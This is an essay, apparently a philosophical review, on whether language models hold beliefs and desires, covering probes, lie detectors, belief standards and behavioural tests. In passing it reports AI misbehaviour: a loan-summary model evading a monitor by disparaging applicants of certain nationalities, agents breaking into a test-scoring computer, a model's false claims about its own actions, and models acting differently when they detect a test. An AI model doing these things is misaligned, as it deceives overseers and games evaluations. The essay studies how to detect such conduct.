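When the library's chatbot writes, "The library closes at six," at least four interpretations fit:

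| What the chatbot believes | What it wants |
|---|---|
| The library closes at six. | To tell visitors the truth |
| The library closes at five. | To make visitors arrive too late |
| The library closes at five. | To play a receptionist in a story set last year |
| Nothing about when the library closes | To give an answer that sounds right |

If a human receptionist said the same thing, we would choose the first interpretation unless we had reason to suspect malice or a joke, because we know what receptionists generally want. The first interpretation is also a sensible starting point for the chatbot, since its developers tried to train it to be helpful. But that training might have produced a system that fits the last interpretation.

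Grzankowski and colleagues quote the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who observed that after a lifetime of letters from a pen friend, we wouldn't need to see him to infer that he had a mind. That is true, but we read his letters assuming that he eats, gets tired and wants company, as other people do. Without any such assumptions, it would be much harder to tell from his letters alone what he believed.

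Smith and colleagues add that the best evidence of deception is catching someone doing what she would not do if she believed what she says. If a receptionist says that the library closes at six but locks up at five every day, we judge what she believes by when she locks up. A chatbot that only converses takes no other actions against which we could check its statements. If it writes "six" in one place and "five" in another, both are statements, and neither is better evidence of what it believes.

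The same problem affects preferences. DeVita cites a 2026 study by Ren and colleagues in which models chose some images over others and music over other sounds. A model that says it likes music and types "music" when offered a choice is consistent, but typing "music" is much like saying it likes music, unless the choice has further consequences that the model takes into account.

### A chatbot that books rooms

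Now suppose the library lets the chatbot reserve study rooms, and a visitor asks for the last full hour of the day. If the chatbot tells her the library closes at six but books the room from four to five, the booking suggests that it believes the library closes at five. The chatbot makes the booking by producing a command, which is also text, but this text determines whether she gets a room she can use.

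Her request also suggests what the chatbot is trying to do, and an interpreter can check this by putting obstacles in its way. If the first room is taken, a chatbot that is trying to get her a room should look for another, while one that is only trying to sound helpful may write "Your room is booked" when it hasn't booked anything.

One can even estimate the chatbot's confidence from its choices. Suppose the visitor says that an hour from five to six is worth ten points to her if the library is open and nothing if it is shut, while an hour from three to four, when it is certainly open, is worth six. Let *p* be the chatbot's confidence that the library closes at six. If the chatbot is trying to do its best for her, it should book the later hour when 10*p* is greater than 6, that is, when *p* is above 0.6. If she says that the earlier hour is worth nine points, it should book the later one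 only when *p* is above 0.9.

This helps with the chatbot that answers "six" to seven visitors out of ten and "five" to the other three. If it is 70 per cent confident that the library closes at six, it should book the later hour when the earlier hour is worth six points, and the earlier hour when it is worth nine. If it books the later hour seven times out of ten in both cases, its answers vary at random, and it isn't weighing how likely the library is to be open. The test assumes that the chatbot is trying to earn the visitor as many points as possible, but other choices can test that assumption too.

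Conduct that seems purposeful might also be a habit. Smith and colleagues discuss a model trained to summarise loan applications for another copy of itself, which decided on them. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summaries. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically, which the monitor did not penalise. It might have been planning to hide what it was doing, but because the task was so narrow, Smith and colleagues think it more likely that the model had only acquired a habit of writing that way.

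They suggest changing the situation to tell the two explanations apart. A dog that whines at the door and then runs out to play may be trying to make its owner think it needs to go out, or may have learned only that whining opens doors. If it keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, the second explanation is more likely. To test the chatbot, one could add a note to its documents that the library is closing at four today. If, without being told to, it moves the booking, warns a visitor who plans to return a book at half past four and stops offering later rooms, the belief that the library closes at four explains more than a collection of separate habits would.

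A model's statements about its own plans can be poor evidence by comparison. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* describes an exercise in which Anthropic had a Claude model, nicknamed Claudius, run a vending machine business in its offices. Claudius claimed to have visited an address in person and said that it would deliver goods wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anyone who predicted its behaviour from these remarks would have wrongly expected it to make the delivery.

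### Agents that work for hours

Some agents built on language models now work for hours, using tools and dealing with obstacles. Smith and colleagues think such agents may be easier to interpret than chatbots, because the agents have more chances to act against what they say. But Smith and colleagues warn that behaviour outside simple experiments also has more possible explanations.

Suppose several agents taking a programming test break into the computer that scores it. An investigator studies what they did and what they wrote while doing it. She concludes that they mainly wanted to find out how the scoring worked, not to steal the answers.

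This attribution of a motive is hard to describe as speaking on the agents' behalf, because the investigator is explaining why the break-in happened. Gauker could treat it as a request, made in the agents' place, for someone to show them how the scoring works, but the investigator isn't passing on a request for others to grant or refuse. Her explanation also affects how to prevent another break-in, since locking the answers away might work if the agents wanted the answers but might not if they wanted to understand the scoring.

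The two motives are hard to tell apart, since an agent could act on either to get a high score. The agents might also have learned a habit of examining whatever scores them, much as the loan model may have learned a way of writing. Their written reasoning is useful evidence, but it is also more text to interpret. Smith and colleagues think researchers can rely on such reasoning to identify deception for now, because current models struggle to carry out complicated plans without writing them down, but they doubt this will last. If an agent could plan without writing anything down, an interpreter would have to rely on its other actions, which might not favour one motive over the other until after the next break-in.

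## Whether inner states settle what a language model believes

An agent that writes nothing down before it acts still has to plan somewhere in its network, and engineers who run the network can record all of its activity. Nobody can do anything like this with Nora. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, call the ability to record everything "perfect internal access" and expect it to help representationalists in particular.

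Suppose engineers look inside the library's chatbot, which says that the library closes at six. A functionalist would look for a state that is caused by the outdated hours in the prompt and that causes the chatbot to answer "six" and book rooms until then. A representationalist would also require the state to represent that the library closes at six. A dispositionalist would say that the belief consists in the chatbot's tendencies, and that its inner workings are only evidence of them. If those tendencies include tendencies to have feelings, such as surprise at finding the doors locked, the chatbot may lack some of them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out in *AI Wellbeing* that, on Schwitzgebel's view, a system without conscious experience could still be a borderline case of a believer.

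### How a probe works

Engineers often search for such states with a probe, a small separate program that tries to tell from a network's activity whether, for example, a sentence is true. They build one in four steps:

1. They collect sentences that they know to be true or false, such as "Paris is in France" and "Lisbon is in Norway".
2. They give each sentence to the network and record its activity at one stage of processing, as a list of thousands of numbers.
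3. They fit a classifier, which multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and answers "true" if the total is above a threshold. A computer adjusts the weights until the answers match the known ones as closely as possible.
4. They test the classifier on new sentences.

The classifier receives only the numbers, not the sentences. If it does well on new sentences, the network's activity must contain information about whether they are true.

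Goldstein and Levinstein's main example comes from the board game Othello. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves, without describing the rules or the board. They then trained probes to predict from the network's activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, and the probes were wrong 1.7 per cent of the time.

But something can contain information without believing it, as a tree's rings contain information about past droughts. In the Othello network's case, the activity might have contained only the list of moves, and the probe might have learned enough about Othello to work out the board from it. Li and colleagues therefore altered the activity that seemed to represent a square, for example from black to white, and the network began to predict moves that suited the altered board. So the network was using the information, but that still doesn't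 amount to believing it, because a person also uses information about a board when she imagines a game or plans a move she decides not to make.

### What went wrong with "not"

In "The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying" (2023), Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell presented a classifier meant to detect from a language model's internal states whether a sentence is true. Levinstein and Herrmann (2025) replied in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. As Friedman and Duede (2026) recount in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Azaria and Mitchell had trained their classifier on affirmative sentences, and Levinstein and Herrmann showed that its success didn't carry over to negated ones.

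A simplified case shows how this can happen. Suppose a network's activity consists of only two numbers:

| Sentence | True or false | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | True | +1 | +1 |
| Lisbon is in Norway. | False | −1 | −1 |
| Lisbon is not in Norway. | True | +1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France. | False | −1 | +1 |

A probe fitted only to affirmative sentences could use either number. If it uses the second, it will classify every affirmative sentence correctly but every negated sentence incorrectly. If it adds the two numbers, the total for a negated sentence will always be zero, so the probe will do no better than chance on those sentences.

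Lennart Bürger and colleagues later concluded that real networks contain something like both numbers, one that tracks truth in general and one that also depends on whether the sentence is negated. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark argued in 2024 that sufficiently large models represent truth in a way that carries over from one set of sentences to another, and that altering this representation can make a model treat a true statement as false. So the failure with negation counts against an early probe and the way its makers tested it, and later probes may avoid that failure.

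Friedman and Duede raise a problem that better probes don't easily solve. Experts accept most of the sentences that engineers know to be true, so a probe that detected expert acceptance would do nearly as well as one that detected truth. A probe can also find only the distinctions that its makers thought of. Friedman and Duede add that results in Othello depend heavily on whether researchers sort the squares into black and white or into the current player's and the opponent's.

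### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set out what an inner state would have to be like to count as representing what a model believes. Suppose engineers have found a kind of activity in the library's chatbot that seems to mark sentences as true, and that it marks "The library closes at six" in this way. They could check it against each standard:

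- **Accuracy.** The representation should generally be right where we would expect the system to have true beliefs. The chatbot is wrong about the closing time, but its prompt contains the old hours, so this mistake hardly counts against the candidate. It would count against the candidate if the activity were wrong just as often about the library's address and other facts that the prompt states correctly.
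- **Coherence.** The activity should also mark "The library closes before seven" as true and "The library closes at five" as false. If it comes in degrees, and the degree for "The library closes at six" is 0.7, the degree for "The library doesn't close at six" should be about 0.3.
- **Uniformity.** The same kind of activity should mark truths about opening hours, geography and arithmetic. Otherwise engineers who fitted a probe to sentences about European capitals couldn't use it to find out what the chatbot believes about the library.
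- **Use.** The activity should help to produce what the chatbot does. If engineers switch it from "true" to "false" for the sentence about six o'clock, the chatbot should stop telling visitors "six" and stop offering them rooms from five to six.

Neither accuracy nor coherence is enough by itself. Herrmann and Levinstein expect many structures in a network to be roughly coherent in the way current probes check. For example, a state that tracked the contents of a reliable encyclopedia would be accurate and coherent even if the model didn't believe the encyclopedia. The standard of use best excludes such states, but Friedman and Duede report that the evidence on use is still unclear.

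Uniformity is the most doubtful of the four as a condition on belief. If Nora's brain stored facts about parties and facts about geography in quite different ways, she would still have beliefs about both. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that the requirement departs from some popular definitions of belief, but they defend it partly because a uniform representation would let researchers discover what a model believes about new subjects. That is a good reason to hope models have such a representation, but a model could have beliefs that researchers find hard to read.

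### Testing probes on lies

People who lie say what they don't believe, so a good detector of beliefs should also detect lies. To test a detector, researchers need examples they already know to be lies. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses a collection in which a reply counts as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement that it otherwise answers correctly. This definition bases what a model believes on what it usually says.

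Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four lie detectors: two probes, one detector that used the probabilities the model gives to words, and a judge that read the model's written reasoning. On 31 models given prompts designed to make them lie, all four detectors did better on more capable models. On 13 models trained to have hidden beliefs, the probes and the probability-based detector did much worse. Only the judge still did well, with a balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on lies and on honest answers) of 0.82, where guessing would give 0.5. Cooney notes that this is partly an artefact, because the researchers had confirmed the hidden beliefs by reading the models' reasoning. He concludes that current detectors can't support highly confident claims about what models believe.

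Role-play is a further problem for probes. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, collected 8,916 responses from three models playing people whose views contradict the facts, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the eight existing probes they tested failed, particularly when the correct and incorrect answers both came from a model given the same role instructions. This suggests that some of the probes had been responding to the role as well as to the truth of the answer.

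Whether a probe has failed depends on whose belief it is meant to detect. Suppose a library's chatbot plays a caretaker from the 1920s who thinks the building closes at eight, and a probe marks "The library closes at eight" as true. That result is wrong if the engineers want to know what the network represents as true of the real library, but it may be right if they want to know what the character believes.

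### Representing the world and acting in it

Goldstein and Levinstein take five conditions from philosophical theories of representation and argue that language models meet all of them.

The Othello network meets the first two conditions, since its states contain information about the board and affect what it does next. The third, from Fodor, requires a system's states to interact roughly as they would in ordinary reasoning. In 2025, researchers traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku produces its outputs. They found that it combines separately stored facts to answer a question, and that when it writes verse, it activates possible rhymes before starting the line that will end with one of them.

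The fourth condition is that relations among the states mirror relations among the things they represent, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. In a 2022 study, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3 small grids with a single 1 among zeros and asked which direction the 1 lay in. When their examples covered only northerly and easterly directions, GPT-3 could still answer correctly about southerly and westerly ones. The last condition is that the states result from a selection process. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is such a process, because it keeps the settings that reduce prediction errors, much as evolution keeps traits that help animals survive.

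They answer the objection that training selects only for predicting words by arguing, much as Grzankowski and colleagues do, that representing the world can help a model predict words. They also mention evidence that favours their view less clearly. The Othello network may choose its moves using thousands of special rules instead of a few general ones, and models that have learned that A is B sometimes fail to recognise that B is A.

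Their case for representation is strong, but it doesn't settle whether models have beliefs, because nearly every theory of belief also requires some disposition to act. They don't think it matters that a chatbot acts only through text, since a person who could act only by writing would still have beliefs. They also cite research on the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and both get nothing if the other player, the responder, refuses. One version of ChatGPT tended to make more generous offers after playing the responder, but a later version did not.

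Agents that write software for hours provide better evidence, because they make plans, test their work and try something else when a plan fails. But Goldstein and Levinstein see three complications. Users set the agents' goals, each session usually starts with no memory of earlier ones, and training may have produced many separate tendencies that depend on how someone words a request. The first is a weak reason for doubt, because a new employee who accepts goals from her manager then has those goals herself.

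They think instability may be the most serious threat, because a slight change in wording can produce very different behaviour. One reply is that each conversation produces a new agent with its own beliefs and desires. Another is that a model has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and its conflicting answers are lies. The second reply is hard to test without a way to tell what a model believes independently of its answers, and Cooney's results suggest that probes can't yet provide one.

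### Agents that keep their beliefs in a file

Some agents contain states that anyone can read. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss agents that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023 to live in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent combines a language model with a file of English sentences about its background, goals and experiences. The program sends important sentences from the file to the model, which writes a plan for the next day and can revise it as things happen. One agent, whose file included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, went round the town inviting residents and asking what they would like to do, and used their suggestions in its plans.

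Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that such agents have beliefs and desires according to a wide range of theories. An interpretivist can explain the agent's many conversations by its desire to hold a party. The sentences in the file have meanings and affect behaviour, as Fodor requires, so an agent's language of thought is English. They also play roughly the roles that beliefs and desires have in common-sense psychology, as Lewis requires. Only theories that require consciousness, or a mind organised much like a human one, are likely to exclude the agents.

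But putting a sentence in the right file doesn't make it a belief. Suppose the library gives its chatbot a file of notes, and someone adds "The library closes at five." If the chatbot keeps telling visitors that the library closes at six and booking rooms until then, it doesn't believe the note, just as Nora doesn't believe a note on her fridge if she never reads it. In Smallville, the sentences do guide what the agents do, but researchers know this because they watched the party take shape. The network that reads the file may also have states of its own that conflict with it, and reading the file wouldn't reveal them.

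### A log of a system's thoughts

In the same paper in which he sets out his broader notion of propositional attitudes, Chalmers proposes that researchers build "thought logging" systems. Such a system would take in the facts about a network's workings, and relevant facts about its surroundings, and produce a running list of what the network believes, wants and intends. His sample log is for a chess program. It records the goal of winning, a judgement with confidence 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, the new goal of making that move, and then the move itself. For the library's chatbot, a similar log might read:

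- Goal: The visitor gets the last full hour of the day.
- Judgement (confidence 0.7): The library closes at six.
- Goal: Book the room from five to six.
- Action: Book the room from five to six.

With such a log, the librarian could see at once whether the chatbot was mistaken or misleading people. Chalmers expects the project to take decades. A complete log may be impossible, because anyone who believes that the library closes at six arguably also believes that it closes at six or the moon is made of cheese, along with infinitely many similar propositions. He suggests recording only the attitudes that are active at the time, or only the most important ones.

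No existing method comes close to producing such a log. Ordinary probes need a separate classifier for each proposition, and engineers must already know when the proposition is true. In 2024, Jiahai Feng and colleagues partly overcame the first limitation with probes that identify names and countries separately and then detect which belong together. These probes can detect "Greg lives in Italy" without a classifier for that sentence.

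Another method, the sparse autoencoder, turns a network's activity into a list of features, only a few of which are active at any moment. Anthropic used one with 34 million possible features on its model Claude 3 Sonnet, and just under half of them seemed to have a meaning people could recognise. Nobody has to choose the propositions in advance, but the method mostly finds concepts rather than propositions. If the features for "library", "close" and "six" are all active, the model may be representing that the library closes at six or that it doesn't.

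Researchers can also try to edit a belief. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues altered a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly there. But when later testers prompted a model edited this way with "Rome has a tower called", it didn't continue with "the Eiffel Tower". Someone who believed the tower was in Rome would probably have thought of it.

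A model's written reasoning is already in sentences and may mention goals, which the other methods rarely identify, but the stated reasons for the model's behavior are often false. A log without the goals would be of limited use, because a reader couldn't distinguish what the chatbot believes from what it is trying to bring about.

What a state represents may also depend on facts outside the network. If libraries in two towns use identical copies of a chatbot with the same prompt, the copies' activity may be exactly the same when a visitor asks about closing time, but each answer is about a different library. Chalmers would allow a log to draw on facts about the surroundings, or to record only the content the copies share.

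### Whether behaviour has to come first

Friedman and Duede think this whole approach has the wrong starting point. Their main objection is that probes can't distinguish believing a claim from accepting it, in the philosopher Michael Bratman's sense. To accept a claim is to treat it as settled for some practical purpose, whether or not one believes it. An organiser who orders food for eighty people may accept that everyone will come, even though she believes a few will stay at home. Acceptance guides action, has to be fairly coherent and can concern any subject, so it could meet most of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards.

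Beliefs change with the evidence, whereas acceptance also changes with what is at stake. If extra meals became very expensive, the organiser might order seventy-five without having learned anything new about her guests. Friedman and Duede say that to find out which state someone is in, we have to watch what they do when the stakes and the evidence change. We would have to do the same with the chatbot, which might treat six o'clock as settled only because its prompt says so.

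They compare probing to studying a bird's feathers in isolation, which wouldn't explain how birds fly. As an alternative, they describe a 2025 study by Jiayi Geng and colleagues. Models first gave their views on questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics, and made related choices, such as which utensils to use. Without looking inside the models, Geng and colleagues found that both the stated views and the choices often shifted after the models debated the subject or read about it.

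The objection succeeds against anyone who infers what a model believes just from a probe fitted to a list of true and false sentences. But engineers can change the stakes and measure the model's internal activity at the same time. Suppose a visitor tells the library's chatbot that she will lose her job if she can't return a document today, and it advises her to arrive by half past four. Its behaviour alone doesn't show whether it has become less confident that the library closes at six or only more careful. If the activity that marks "The library closes at six" is the same as it was for visitors with nothing to lose, it is more likely that the chatbot has only become more careful. Friedman and Duede say that designing suitable data for such tests is a research task in itself.

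Studying behaviour alone has a similar weakness, which Friedman and Duede partly acknowledge, because a model might behave differently when it detects a test. The study of plastics also doesn't show whether the models changed their minds or only went along with the conversation. Friedman and Duede could reply that the finding is useful either way, and for many purposes it is. They don't reject research on inner mechanisms, and their position is strongest as a claim about where such research has to start.

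### Whether the label "belief" depends on interpretation

They are right on that point. Every method of deciding which inner state is a belief at some stage requires making sense of what the system does. To apply the standard of accuracy, engineers must judge where the chatbot ought to have true beliefs, given what it has received. Lewis asks us to interpret Karl in the same way. To apply the standard of use, they must judge what someone who believed that the library closes at six would do. Researchers who test lie detectors decide what a model believes from its other answers, and Cooney's models had to act on their hidden beliefs in new tasks. Chalmers himself thinks that having beliefs and desires plausibly consists partly in acting in ways that would satisfy those desires if those beliefs were true.

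Even if engineers have to interpret a model's conduct to identify its inner states, its beliefs needn't depend on anyone's interpretation. People first judged thermometers by whether they rose when things felt hotter, then used good ones to discover that a deep cellar, which feels warm in winter and cool in summer, stays at nearly the same temperature all year. Similarly, engineers could identify a state by its role in cases where a chatbot's conduct leaves little doubt, and then use it in cases where several interpretations fit. If the state marked "The library closes at five" as true while the chatbot told a visitor "six", they would have good evidence that the chatbot wasn't simply mistaken, which would be a fact about it whether or not anyone had looked.

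This supports claim (a), that attributing beliefs and desires requires a certain attitude to the subject, only if (a) is read as a claim about how people learn to recognise beliefs. It does not support claim (b), that attributions are true only relative to such an attitude. Engineers also don't need to assert anything on the chatbot's behalf, although they rely heavily on its output.

The inner facts may still leave open some questions about what the chatbot believes. Suppose one state controls what it tells visitors about closing time, another controls which rooms it books, and the two conflict. Engineers could describe both states completely and predict everything the chatbot would do, but they might find nothing else in the network that makes one state, rather than the other, the chatbot's belief.
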